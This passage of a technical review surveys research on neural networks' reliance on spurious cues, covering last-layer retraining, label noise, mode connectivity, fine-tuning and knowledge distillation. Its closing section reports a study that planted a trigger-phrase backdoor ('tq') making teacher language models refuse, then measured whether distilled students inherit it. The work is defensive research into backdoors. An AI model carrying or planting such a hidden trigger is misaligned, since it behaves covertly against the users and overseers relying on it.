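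In the last row, the researchers left minority images out of the network's initial training and used them only to refit its last layer. On CelebA, this worked better than using the minority images in both stages. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that a network fits its training images, so its features for those images differ from its features for new images of the same kind. A last layer refitted to the training images then does less well on new ones. They offer the same explanation for Waterbirds, but the scores there are practically the same (90.2% and 89.9%). They recommend collecting a separate balanced set for refitting.

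The repair reduces accuracy on data like the training data. With validation images, average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. This drop is expected because the model gives up a cue that is usually right.

The method also worked on ordinary photographs. A network pretrained on ImageNet, with a last layer fitted to unaltered photographs, correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds but only 86% on randomly chosen ones. Refitting the last layer on images with random backgrounds improved both scores, as well as accuracy on objects placed over paintings.

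The method's main limitation is that a developer must know the cue and have images in which it misleads. These images are rarest where the problem is worst, as with blond men in CelebA. New weights also cannot add information that the features lack, so the method should fail on MNIST-CIFAR when the cue matches the label in every training image.

### When the labels are noisier than the cue

In Waterbirds and Dominoes, the object always determines the label. Real labels contain mistakes, which Ye and colleagues argue can undermine last-layer refitting. They proved this for a simplified, fully linear network. In their training data, the label equals a core signal plus noise with variance η²_core, and the cue equals the label plus noise with variance η²_cue. At test time, the cue consists only of its noise.

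The training loss is lowest when the network gives the core signal a weight of

α = η²_cue / (η²_core + η²_cue)

and gives the cue the remaining 1 − α. The less noisy of the two therefore gets more weight. The network learns a mixture of both because each helps to correct the other's errors, which explains why networks often learn the object even when they have a good cue.

The difficulty comes at the refitting stage. Suppose the network has combined both signals into a single feature, α × core + (1 − α) × cue. A new last layer can only multiply this feature by some number. Restoring the core signal to full strength means multiplying by 1/α, which also magnifies the cue's noise. The squared error is then

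1 + η²_core / η²_cue

times the lowest possible error. If the core noise has variance 1 and the cue noise has variance 4, α is 0.8 and the error is 1.25 times the minimum. If the variances are the other way round, α is 0.2 and the error is five times the minimum. A smaller multiplier would magnify the noise less, but would leave the core signal too weak.

Ye and colleagues proved that the same ratio limits the error in wider linear networks when the core signal is less noisy than the cue. When the cue is less noisy, the error stays above the minimum by an amount that can grow with the ratio. The cow and camel example is the second case, because the ground predicts the label better than the animal's shape does.

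The theory was tested on images by changing some of the labels at random. In Dominoes, the share of wrong labels ranged from 0% to 20% for the photographs and, separately, for the digits. The ResNet-18 had already been trained on ImageNet, so its accuracy could be compared with a last layer fitted before and after training on Dominoes. That training increased accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when the photographs' labels were more reliable than the digits'. As the photographs' labels became less reliable than the digits' labels, the gain turned into a loss of up to 12 points.

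Waterbirds followed the same pattern. Training with correct labels produced a 1.81-point gain, but training with 10% of the labels wrong produced a 5.5-point loss. As the theory would predict, training was already harmful when 6% of the labels were wrong, just above the 5% of images with misleading backgrounds.

This shows that Kirichenko and colleagues tested a favourable case, but not that label noise stops a network from learning the object. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels wrong, refitting the last layer still gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.6% on correctly labelled test images. The training had made the network's features worse, but they still contained most of the information about the birds.

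Ye and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which gives their paper its title. They compress a pretrained network's features by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most, without using the labels. They freeze these compressed features, train a second copy of the network alongside them in the ordinary way, and then refit the last layer on both sets of features. By default, the frozen features make up a quarter of the total.

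With 10% of labels wrong, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.6% to 92.4%. On Dominoes, the average over all 25 combinations of noise rose by 4.1 points to 78.1%. But the frozen features alone did better than the default mixture on the noisy Waterbirds data, reaching 93.1%. Much of the benefit on Waterbirds apparently came from preserving what the network had learned from ImageNet, and a network that starts from random weights would have much less to preserve.

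### Features that training suppresses

Other experiments found networks whose features contained little information about the object. Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) also used decoding on synthetic data with several correlation strengths, and found that networks trained on some of those datasets failed to represent an attribute that predicted the label. Kirichenko and colleagues cite this paper and accept that such datasets exist, but argue that networks do learn the object in many difficult practical cases.

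Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, raised the possibility that long training makes the problem worse. They analysed networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. Early in training, a few groups of hidden units grow much faster than the rest and come to determine the output. For one symmetrical kind of dataset, they proved that the network eventually depends only on these units, provided that a smaller network with four units behaves as it did in their simulations. A network starts with random features that respond weakly to many things, and the theory suggests that it could lose some useful ones during training.

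They tested this on Dominoes images with all ten CIFAR-10 classes. In the training images, each class always appeared with one particular digit. They trained a ResNet-18 for 256 passes through the data and, at intervals, fitted a linear classifier to its features to recognise the photographs in images whose digits were random.

This classifier was at most about 45% accurate, compared with about 90% for a network trained the same way on the photographs alone. The same features gave about 99% accuracy on the digits. Guessing the object would give 10%, so the features did contain some information about the photographs. But the researchers point out that features learned from digits may help with photographs, as they did in Kirichenko and colleagues' control, so 45% may overstate what the network had learned about the objects.

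Accuracy also fell by about 8 percentage points between passes 64 and 256 when the classifier had a light penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, although the classifier's weights became about 50 times as large as those of the penalised one. Training had therefore made the information about the photographs faint compared with the digits, but had not erased it. For a developer with only a few balanced images, faint information might be little better than none, because a classifier with very large weights is sensitive to small variations in its input.

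Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest stopping training early to keep such features usable, but note that this may reduce accuracy on ordinary test images.

In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, David Yunis trained a small fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR, with the digit always matching the label, and examined its weights directly. Yunis used the singular value decomposition, which breaks a layer's weights into input patterns and ranks them by how strongly the layer responds to each. The two highest-ranked patterns in the first layer were digit detectors, with little signal in the photograph half.

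The thesis's experiments found that networks used the photographs only after a special form of training, although one sentence can be read as saying that ordinary networks use them too. Yunis repeatedly retrained the network from new starting weights, each time blocking every layer from using the three highest-ranked patterns from the round before, along with those already blocked. In the early rounds, swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong. In later rounds the network relied increasingly on the photographs, until swapping them produced errors on more than 70% of images. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell as the network lost access to the digits.

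This is good evidence that the photographs were learnable and that simpler patterns had kept the network from learning them. It matches what Shah and colleagues found about the results of ordinary training. Yunis also decoded the vehicle from the networks' middle layers, with 65.1% accuracy for five networks from early rounds and 69.3% for five from late rounds. The improvement is uncertain because the second figure has a margin of 3.9 points. Yunis adds that both figures are probably too high, because the decoder was nearly as powerful as the networks.

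### Two results at the same correlation strength

Two results still conflict for cars and trucks at a correlation strength of 95%. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained with SGD learned the object well. Vasudeva and colleagues, comparing SGD with Adam, found a worst-group accuracy of 0.81% with SGD. The correlation strength and the choice of SGD cannot explain the gap, because they were the same in both studies. Both studies also used residual networks and the same kind of images.

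The decoded accuracies are closer together than the worst-group accuracies. Vasudeva and colleagues' SGD network scored 71.04%, well below the near-optimal result in the earlier paper but above the 61.4% for a network trained on digits alone, so it had probably learned something about vehicles. Its score of 1.66% with the digit blacked out does not rule this out, because a network that treats the black rectangle as a digit may give every image the same label, whatever its features contain.

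The most plausible explanation is that the networks trained for different lengths of time and with different settings. Kirichenko and colleagues made 500 passes through the data in batches of 32, with a learning rate that started at 0.01 and gradually fell. They also used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Many passes can make up for the object's weak training signal, and weight decay discourages memorising the exceptions that supply half of that signal.

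This explanation is an inference from the set-ups. Testing it would require training one network on the same images with both sets of settings. But Vasudeva and colleagues found that changing only the optimiser raised decoded accuracy considerably, so such choices can matter.

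## Does fine-tuning on clean data remove the cue?

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Lubana and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean images, meaning images without the cue, usually doesn't remove a network's reliance on the cue. The network classifies clean images reasonably well afterwards, but follows the cue again when it reappears. They reached this result by asking whether a path of low loss connects two networks that rely on different cues.

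### Paths through the loss landscape

A network with a million parameters is a point in a space with a million dimensions. The loss gives each point a height, and researchers call the resulting surface the loss landscape. Training moves downhill until it reaches a point where the loss is close to zero, known as a minimiser or mode. Networks that start from different random weights end at different points. A path between two of them has no barrier if

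L(γ(t)) ≤ (1 − t) · L(θ₁) + t · L(θ₂) for every t from 0 to 1,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two networks' parameters and γ(t) is the point reached at position t on the path. The two networks are then mode connected along that path.

A linear path is a weighted average of the parameters:

γ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

A quadratic path bends towards a third point, θ₁₂:

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

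Researchers find the third point by training. They sample points along the curve and adjust θ₁₂ to lower the loss there.

A very small network shows how a straight path between two sets of weights can change the output even when a bent path preserves it. Suppose the output is ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) + ReLU(w₃x). With weights (1, −1, 0), this is the absolute value of x. Swapping the first two weights gives (−1, 1, 0) and the same function. Halfway along the straight path between them, all three weights are zero, so the output is zero. But the third unit allows a bent path, (1, −1, 0) → (0, −1, 1) → (−1, 0, 1) → (−1, 1, 0), along which the output is always the absolute value of x.

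These two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, so the barrier between them is not evidence that their mechanisms differ. Researchers therefore often try to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before testing the straight path. Finding the best order exactly is too hard, so Lubana and colleagues used an approximate method that matches the neurons one layer at a time.

### Do different mechanisms rule out a straight path?

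An earlier theorem guarantees a low-loss path between any two minimisers if every layer has at least one more neuron than it needs to fit the data. The proof does not depend on how the data are distributed. Lubana and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore applies even when one network relies on the background and the other on shape, as long as both fit the same dataset.

To find out how simple such a path can be, the researchers trained two kinds of image network, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, on versions of Dominoes and the two box datasets with and without cues. Quadratic paths connected networks that relied on different attributes, but linear paths did not, even after the neurons were reordered. The quadratic paths had low loss only on the kind of data used to find them. When the researchers randomised the cue, accuracy changed along the path because the network at one end relied on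 the cue and the network at the other did not.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two minimisers, even after reordering, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar, meaning that they are invariant to different interventions. They offer a proof for a simplified network with one hidden layer:

1. Both networks fit the training data exactly. If the straight path between them has no barrier, the output stays constant along it.
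2. This is possible only if the same hidden units are active in both networks on every example.
3. A rule with one cut-off and a rule with several cut-offs activate units on different shares of the examples, so no reordering can make the two networks match.
4. No straight low-loss path therefore connects networks that rely on attributes of different complexity.

This is the converse of the conjecture, because it shows that different mechanisms rule out a straight path, whereas the conjecture infers different mechanisms from the lack of one. The converse is more useful for studying fine-tuning, because if a straight path still connects a fine-tuned network to the original, the network cannot have switched to an attribute of different complexity. But the proof covers only this simplified network, and assumes that each network uses only the simplest attribute that predicts the label in its training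 data.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar pattern in text classifiers. Their fine-tuned models fell into clusters that generalised in different ways, with straight low-loss paths within each cluster and barriers between clusters. But a barrier can have other causes. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), two networks typically have a straight low-loss path between them only if they shared the early part of their training or researchers have reordered their neurons to match. A barrier between two independently trained networks may therefore only mean that the reordering failed. This is less of a concern with fine-tuning, where one network starts from the other's parameters.

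### How the learning rate matters

The learning rate controls the size of each training step. Lubana and colleagues trained networks for 100 passes on images with cues, starting at a learning rate of 0.1. They then fine-tuned the networks for another 100 passes on images without cues, using different starting rates.

After fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate, a straight low-loss path still connected the network to the original, and the two responded similarly to the counterfactual test sets. A large rate produced a loss barrier between them, and the fine-tuned network's output no longer depended on the cue. But large steps destroy much of what the network has learned, so it needs almost as much clean data as a new network would. With only 2,500 clean images, fine-tuning at a large rate often gave poor accuracy on images without cues, and Lubana and colleagues left those results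 out of their comparison. Networks fine-tuned at small and medium rates scored between 67% and 77% on Dominoes images without garments, compared with 48.5% for the control network trained from scratch.

The one exception was a network whose original training images all carried the cue. Fine-tuning it with even a small learning rate changed its behaviour and produced a barrier. The network had learned nothing useful about the photographs, so it had to develop a new mechanism to classify the clean images. It could still follow the garment cue when an image contained one.

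### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If networks on a straight low-loss path tend to share a mechanism, breaking the connection might change the mechanism. This is the idea behind connectivity-based fine-tuning, which Lubana and colleagues proposed. It starts from the original parameters θ_C and looks for new parameters θ that minimise

L_CE(D_NC; θ) + L_B + (1/K) · L_I

where D_NC is the set of clean images and K is the number of classes.

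The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean images, which keeps the network accurate without the cue.

The second is the barrier term:

L_B = the average over t of |1 − L_CE(D_C; γ(t))|

Here D_C is the original training data and γ(t) is a random point on the straight path between θ and θ_C, most often near the middle. The term pushes the loss at that point towards 1, the loss when the model gives the correct label a probability of about 37%. Without a fixed target, training could raise the loss without limit.

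The third is the invariance term:

L_I = Σₖ ‖(average features of class k in D_C) − (average features of class k in D_NC)‖²

For example, it makes the network's features for trucks with ankle boots resemble its features for trucks alone. Because it compares class averages, it doesn't need the same photograph with and without a garment.

To test the method, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on 47,500 images and fine-tuned them on 2,500 clean ones. They compared the method with fine-tuning at a medium rate (0.01) and a small rate (0.001), with last-layer retraining, and with a method that refits the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network. The table gives accuracy on Dominoes when 90% of the original training images had a garment.

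| Method | Garment removed | Correct garment | Random garment | Random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 68.8% | 95.1% | 40.0% | 57.5% |
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 67.3% | 95.2% | 31.2% | 65.6% |
| Last layer only | 63.3% | 77.0% | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| Last layer, then whole network | 61.2% | 60.8% | 31.2% | 26.6% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 67.2% | 68.7% | 61.5% | 14.9% |

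A network that ignored the garment would have the same accuracy in the first three columns and about 10% in the last. After medium-rate fine-tuning, however, swapping a correct garment for a random one lowers accuracy by 55.1 points, and the drop is between 53 and 55 points at all four cue proportions tested. Reducing the proportion from 90% to 60% did not help, probably because the remaining garments are just as reliable.

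With connectivity-based fine-tuning, the same swap lowers accuracy by only 7.2 points. On images without garments, accuracy is 1.6 points lower than with medium-rate fine-tuning, and 5.4 points lower at a cue proportion of 60%. Lubana and colleagues describe the resulting representations as completely invariant to the cues, which overstates the result, since a random garment still lowers accuracy and the garment still influences some answers when the photograph is random.

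In the fourth row, a random garment halves the network's accuracy, so the network does not ignore garments. Comparing only a correct garment with no garment would miss this, because accuracy is almost the same in both cases. The exact figure is uncertain because the paper gives 31.2% for three different methods, which may be a copying error.

The new method worked much less well on CIFAR-100. At a cue proportion of 90%, it scored 28.5% without the cue, 72.9% with the correct cue, 23.2% with a random cue and 46.0% with a random photograph, where guessing would give 1%. It did better than medium-rate fine-tuning, which scored 25.2%, 79.2%, 9.8% and 57.9% on the same four tests, but the network still relied heavily on the cue. One possible reason is that 2,500 clean images provide only 25 per class, which makes the class averages in the invariance term imprecise.

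The comparison also favours the new method because its barrier and invariance terms use the original training images during fine-tuning, while the other methods use only the clean ones. Some of its advantage may come from comparing the two kinds of image.

### Which term does the work?

Lubana and colleagues also removed each of the two extra terms in turn. These are the Dominoes results at a cue proportion of 90%:

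| Version | Garment removed | Correct garment | Random garment | Random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 67.2% | 68.7% | 61.5% | 14.9% |
| Without the barrier term | 67.1% | 91.9% | 55.5% | 32.9% |
| Without the invariance term | 66.0% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 6.3% |

The invariance term alone reduces the network's reliance on garments but does not eliminate it. It was even less effective alone on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with a random photograph was 82.2%, so adding the barrier term made a large difference on that dataset.

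With the barrier term alone, the network does badly whenever an image contains a garment. Lubana and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to avoid the class that the garment indicates. The 6.3% in the last column is below chance, which fits this explanation. But a correct garment should then do more harm than a random one, and the two accuracies are nearly the same. Most of the damage seems to come from the presence of any garment. The barrier term may cause this directly. Some of the points it samples lie close to the new network, so it also raises that network's loss on the original images, most of which have garments.

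### Why last-layer retraining fails on clean images

Last-layer retraining did poorly in these experiments, but it worked well for Kirichenko and colleagues on Waterbirds and CelebA. It also raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction.

The difference most likely comes from the data used for retraining. In Kirichenko and colleagues' group-balanced sets, the cue often conflicts with the label, so training penalises a layer that follows it. Lubana and colleagues' clean images contain no cues, so training on them doesn't penalise a layer for following the cue.

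An example with two features shows how this works. Let o be +1 for a truck and −1 for a car. Let c be +1 for the cue that goes with trucks, −1 for the cue that goes with cars, and 0 if there is no cue. Suppose the network has learned the features

A = o + 3c and B = c.

On clean images, c is 0, so A equals o and B is always 0. A new last layer can classify every clean image correctly by giving A a weight of 1 and ignoring B. But for a truck with the cue for cars, A is 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies the truck as a car. The same layer would misclassify half of a group-balanced set, so training on that set would instead produce the combination A − 3B, which equals o whatever the cue is.

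Clean images cannot teach the layer to subtract B. For the logistic loss, the gradient for a weight is

(predicted probability − label) × feature.

A linear classifier can keep relying on a cue that is absent from its new training data. If the feature for that cue is 0 in every new image, the gradient for its weight is also 0, so fine-tuning does not change the weight. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) give this explanation in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*. *LEVI* (2024) includes a similar lemma and adds that if the new data contain a different cue, the model can end up relying on both.

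The argument differs slightly between the two kinds of retraining. When a developer fine-tunes the whole network, weights that respond only to the cue keep their old values. In last-layer retraining, the new layer's weights start from scratch, so the layer doesn't inherit the old one's reliance on the cue. This retraining goes wrong because features such as A respond to both the object and the cue. The argument is only approximate for convolutional networks, because the same filters scan both halves of a Dominoes image, so training on photographs also changes how those filters respond to garments.

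### Testing the explanation

A direct test would be to fine-tune the same Dominoes networks separately on 2,500 images without garments and on 2,500 images with random ones. Neither group ran this test, and their experiments also differed in other ways. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the last layer with a penalty that drives many weights to zero, while Lubana and colleagues trained it with gradient descent at a learning rate of 30. In Lubana and colleagues' original training data, no garment indicated the wrong class.

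Salman and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on a version of ImageNet with a yellow square added to some of the dog photographs, then adapted it to other datasets without squares. They measured how often adding a square to a correctly classified image caused the network to misclassify it. Networks trained on ImageNet with the squares were more sensitive to them than networks trained on unaltered photographs. The effect was larger when they retrained only the last layer than when they fine-tuned the whole network, and most other types of network resisted it better when the whole network was fine-tuned.

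The researchers then added squares to the new training data, spread evenly across the classes. Fine-tuning the whole network on this data removed the sensitivity. This supports the explanation, because the same procedure had failed without the squares. Last-layer retraining still did not remove the sensitivity completely.

They found the same with a natural cue. Networks trained to tell old faces from young ones, on data with too many old men and young women, learned to associate men with old age. Retraining the last layer on a set balanced by both age and gender left some of this association. Conflicting examples are therefore not always enough. They penalise the use of the cue, but a new last layer can remove the cue's influence only if the existing features let the layer separate the cue from the object.

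Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments on texture support the same conclusion. They retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images edited to remove their original textures. When shape and texture indicated different objects, retraining raised the share of answers that matched the shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on the edited images reached 81.4%.

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found that fairly small, deliberate changes to the fine-tuning data could correct biases inherited from pretraining, often with a negligible effect on performance.

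Fine-tuning cannot be expected to help when the cue still correlates with the label in the new data. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model in which one component responded to text annotations in the corners of the images. The model showed this spurious behaviour on 123 images before fine-tuning, and on 121 of them after the researchers fine-tuned the whole network. The annotations correlated with how common disease was at each institution, so nothing in the training data discouraged the model from using them.

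### Does a barrier mean that the old mechanism is gone?

Later research has used connectivity-based fine-tuning for machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples from a network. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) applied several unlearning methods to unusual photographs of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. Accuracy on those photographs fell to around 50%, about the same as for a network that had never seen them. But for several of the methods, accuracy returned to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on only the remaining training images, so the photographs' influence had evidently survived in the weights.

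Siddiqui and colleagues found that this recovery was most likely when the unlearned network stayed close to the original in parameter space. Connectivity-based fine-tuning, which they tried as a defence, created a larger barrier than the other methods but protected less well than adding random noise to the weights or pushing them away from their original values. The distance between the two networks' weights predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the presence of a barrier did.

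This weakens the case that barriers are a sign that a network has discarded what it learned, but it does not refute the original results. Siddiqui and colleagues used a version of the barrier term with a very small weight and no invariance term, and they aimed to erase examples, not to stop a network from using a cue. Their work is also not fully independent, because David Krueger is an author of both papers.

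Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, tested straight paths between language models that had unlearned some data and models retrained without those data. They found barriers between most of the pairs and concluded that the models relied on different mechanisms. Models along a single low-loss path could also differ greatly in how much private information they leaked, even when they scored similarly on forgetting and retaining knowledge. Finding a low-loss path therefore doesn't replace testing the behaviour of interest. Testing for reliance on a cue means removing or randomising the cue.

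Neither of these unlearning papers repeats the Dominoes comparison, so the evidence that connectivity-based fine-tuning reduces reliance on a planted cue still comes from the researchers who invented the method.

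## Does a distilled model inherit its teacher's cues?

Knowledge distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to turn a large model into a smaller one that takes less compute to run. In most experiments, the data used for distillation mattered more than the teacher. Students tended to pick up cues in that data, even if the teacher ignored them, and seldom picked up cues that were missing from it.

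### Why matching outputs is not enough

An ordinary label names one class. A teacher's output gives every class a probability, such as 90% for "truck" and 8% for "car", which tells the student more about each image. The standard distillation loss is

the average over distillation images x of Σₖ pₖ(x) · log(pₖ(x) / qₖ(x))

where pₖ is the teacher's probability for class k and qₖ is the student's. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero only if the two models' outputs are identical on those images. It does not depend on how either model arrived at its output.

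Suppose a teacher recognises cars and trucks by shape, and a developer distils it on images that pair every truck with a 1 and every car with a 0. Half the photographs are clear and half are unclear, and the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the clear ones and 70% on the unclear ones. A student that uses only the digit cannot distinguish the two kinds, so its best output is 80% on all of them. Its loss is 0.032, compared with 0.225 for a student that gives both classes 50%. Using the digit alone therefore removes about 86% of the loss, leaving only 14% that the student could reduce by learning to use the photograph.

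### Three ways to copy a teacher

Wu and colleagues tested this on the version of Dominoes that combines a photograph, a garment and a "box", their name for a patch of random pixels. All the networks were ResNet-18s, so no student was too small to copy its teacher. The students had no access to the true labels. The seven possible datasets make 49 pairings of teacher and student. Each pairing had seven tests, which gives 343 accuracies for each distillation loss. The researchers repeated every run with three random seeds.

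They compared three losses. One was the output matching described above. Another, Jacobian matching, adds the penalty

‖J_S(x) − J_T(x)‖²

where J records how much each class probability changes when each pixel changes slightly. If small changes to the garment don't affect the teacher's output, they shouldn't affect the student's either. Srinivas and Fleuret, who introduced the method in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018), showed that it is equivalent to matching outputs on images with a little added noise. It therefore compares the models in the immediate neighbourhood of each image, which is still far from replacing one garment with another.

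Contrastive distillation compares the features in each network's second-to-last layer. A small additional network, h, estimates the probability that a teacher's features z_T and a student's features z_S came from the same image. Training maximises

E_same[log h(z_T, z_S)] + N · E_different[log(1 − h(z_T, z_S))]

where E_same averages over pairs from the same image, E_different averages over unrelated pairs, and N is the number of unrelated pairs for each matching one. The student does well if its features reveal which image the teacher processed. Wu and colleagues describe all three methods as using only inputs and outputs, but this one clearly uses internal features.

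### How a student acquires a new cue

With output matching, the student picked up the box cue almost completely when the box appeared in both the teacher's training images and the distillation images. Its accuracy from the box alone was close to 100%, but it learned little about the photograph. Like the teacher, it relied on the box. This does not prove that the student inherited the cue, because simplicity bias could have led it to the box even if the teacher had ignored it.

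A student could also learn a cue that its teacher had never encountered:

1. The teacher trains on images in which the position of a box indicates the class. None of them contains a garment.
2. The distillation images contain both a box and a garment. For an image with an ankle boot and the box position for trucks, the teacher's output is "truck" because of the box.
3. The student can match that output by using either the box or the boot, and it learns to use the boot.
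4. On a test image with a boot and no box, the student's output is "truck", whereas the teacher could only guess.

Wu and colleagues call this secondary transfer. In their general description, the test contains the cue found only in the teacher's data, but this is probably a slip, because the student never encountered that cue.

Jacobian matching made secondary transfer less likely. Students learned less about cues that appeared only in the distillation images, and in some cases more about cues that appeared only in the teacher's data, though most of the differences were small. The researchers recommend the method when the teacher's data are cleaner than the student's.

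Contrastive distillation brought the students' outputs closest to the teachers' and strongly suppressed learning of the box when only one of the two datasets contained it. But it also slowed the learning of everything else and reduced accuracy by around 40%, apparently on a version in which the box's pixel values also indicate the class. A student that learns less about every attribute will also learn less about the cue. Wu and colleagues stopped every run after a fixed number of passes and suggest that longer training might recover the lost accuracy. Longer training might also bring back the cue, but they did not test this.

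### Clean teachers, contaminated data

A second experiment used strings of 0s and 1s as a stand-in for text. Control bits select one of several three-bit groups, and the label is that group's parity, or whether it has an odd or even number of 1s. The parity of two other bits is an easy cue that matches the label in a chosen share of the distillation examples. The teacher learned only the hard task of finding the selected group's parity, so it had no spurious mechanism to pass on.

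Wu and colleagues tested students on strings in which the easy bits were random. Both a simple fully connected network and a small transformer learned the hard task unless every distillation example contained the cue. The more often the cue appeared, the more training steps they needed. Jacobian matching reduced the steps for the fully connected network, but this method still required some examples without the cue. The researchers warn that their results vary with the type of data and should not be generalized.

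A later experiment found a similar pattern in photographs. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) distilled ImageNet models into smaller students that had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. They added a handwritten digit to the corner of some images. The digit corresponded to the kind of bird in the distillation images but was random in the test images. The table gives test accuracy; guessing would score 20%.

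| Teacher and student | Images with a digit | Teacher | Output matching | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | 50% | 97.6% | 83.9% | 91.7% |
| | 100% | 97.2% | 45.6% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet101, MobileNet | 50% | 98.0% | 62.7% | 92.7% |
| | 100% | 98.4% | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16, EfficientFormer | 50% | 99.6% | 72.7% | 92.1% |
| | 100% | 99.6% | 24.0% | 58.3% |

Without digits, the students trained by output matching scored 90% to 92%. The teachers almost ignored the digits, so the students must have learned to use them from the distillation images.

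SubDistill also matches internal activations at four layers, after finding the part of each teacher layer that matters most for the five birds. Those activations presumably differ between photographs of the same species, so a student cannot predict them from the digit. But matching internal features was not enough alone. When every image had a digit, three other methods that match them scored at most 30.7% for the second pair of networks and 28.5% for the third. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose settings and stopping times using validation images with random digits, which a developer who hadn't noticed the cue could not do.

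### When the teacher is wrong

Students can also copy a teacher's mistakes. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models on images, sound and text. As a control, they replaced the teacher's output with equal probabilities for every class. This often improved accuracy more than a real teacher did, so a gain from distillation doesn't necessarily show that the student learned anything from the teacher. Where students became measurably more like their teachers, agreement rose more on the teachers' wrong answers than on their right ones. Part of this difference is expected, because two accurate models already agree on most of the right answers.

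*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied the reverse of ordinary distillation, in which a weak teacher labels data for a stronger student. The student's advantage over its teacher tended to shrink as the share of minority-group examples in the student's data moved away from the share in the teacher's. When the teacher had been trained on biased data, giving the student a more balanced set of images reduced its advantage, probably because the cue misleads the teacher on more of those images and so more of the labels are wrong.

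A teacher can also score an answer without using the question. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal for each word or word fragment. *When Teachers Mislead* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) recalculated these signals with the question removed. Ignoring the large signals that barely changed raised the average score of Qwen students on visual understanding tests from 50.5 to 54.0. This suggests that those signals were unhelpful, but not that the students had acquired a particular spurious mechanism.

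### Does a student keep its teacher's robustness?

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) trained teachers with methods meant to reduce reliance on cues, then distilled them into students, using BERT, T5, ResNet and ViT models of several sizes. On average, students differed from their teachers by 5.1 points on ordinary test data and 7.3 points on data where the cue fails, and the teachers generally did better. The paper also reports that the gap between scores on the two tests differed by 12.7 points between teachers and students. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since losses of 5.1 and 7.3 points would widen the gap by only 2.2.

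Where the cue fails, models of the student's size trained without a teacher differed from the distilled students by only 0.7 points. Most of the students' weakness therefore seems to come from their size and training data, not from distillation. Larger teachers did not reliably help. Better training data reduced the 7.3-point difference to 5.4, distilling through a series of progressively smaller models reduced it to 5.9, and starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it to 6.5.

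Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024), in *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, found that distilling several teachers into one student could still lower worst-group accuracy, even after they had repaired the teachers by last-layer retraining. They attribute this to the student's smaller capacity, because the disparity shrank when the student and teachers were the same size.

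*Correlation or Causation* (2025) found a similar pattern in reasoning models. It tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning and were unaffected by irrelevant instructions. DeepSeek-R1 met both conditions on five of six tasks, but a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from it met them on only three. An instruction-tuned model built from the same Qwen base also met them on three, so the distilled model gained accuracy from DeepSeek-R1 but not its robustness.

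### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data?

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, separated the two possibilities by training students with and without a teacher on the same prompts. They gave teachers of 3 to 4 billion parameters a backdoor that made them refuse requests with the letters "tq" added. They distilled each teacher into a student of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. The students without a teacher learned from human-written answers, except that the answer to each of the 150 triggered prompts was the same refusal.

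The table gives each model's selectivity, which is its refusal rate with "tq" minus its average refusal rate with six other two-letter strings.

| Model family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, at the end | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen, random | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
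| Llama, random | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma, random | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |

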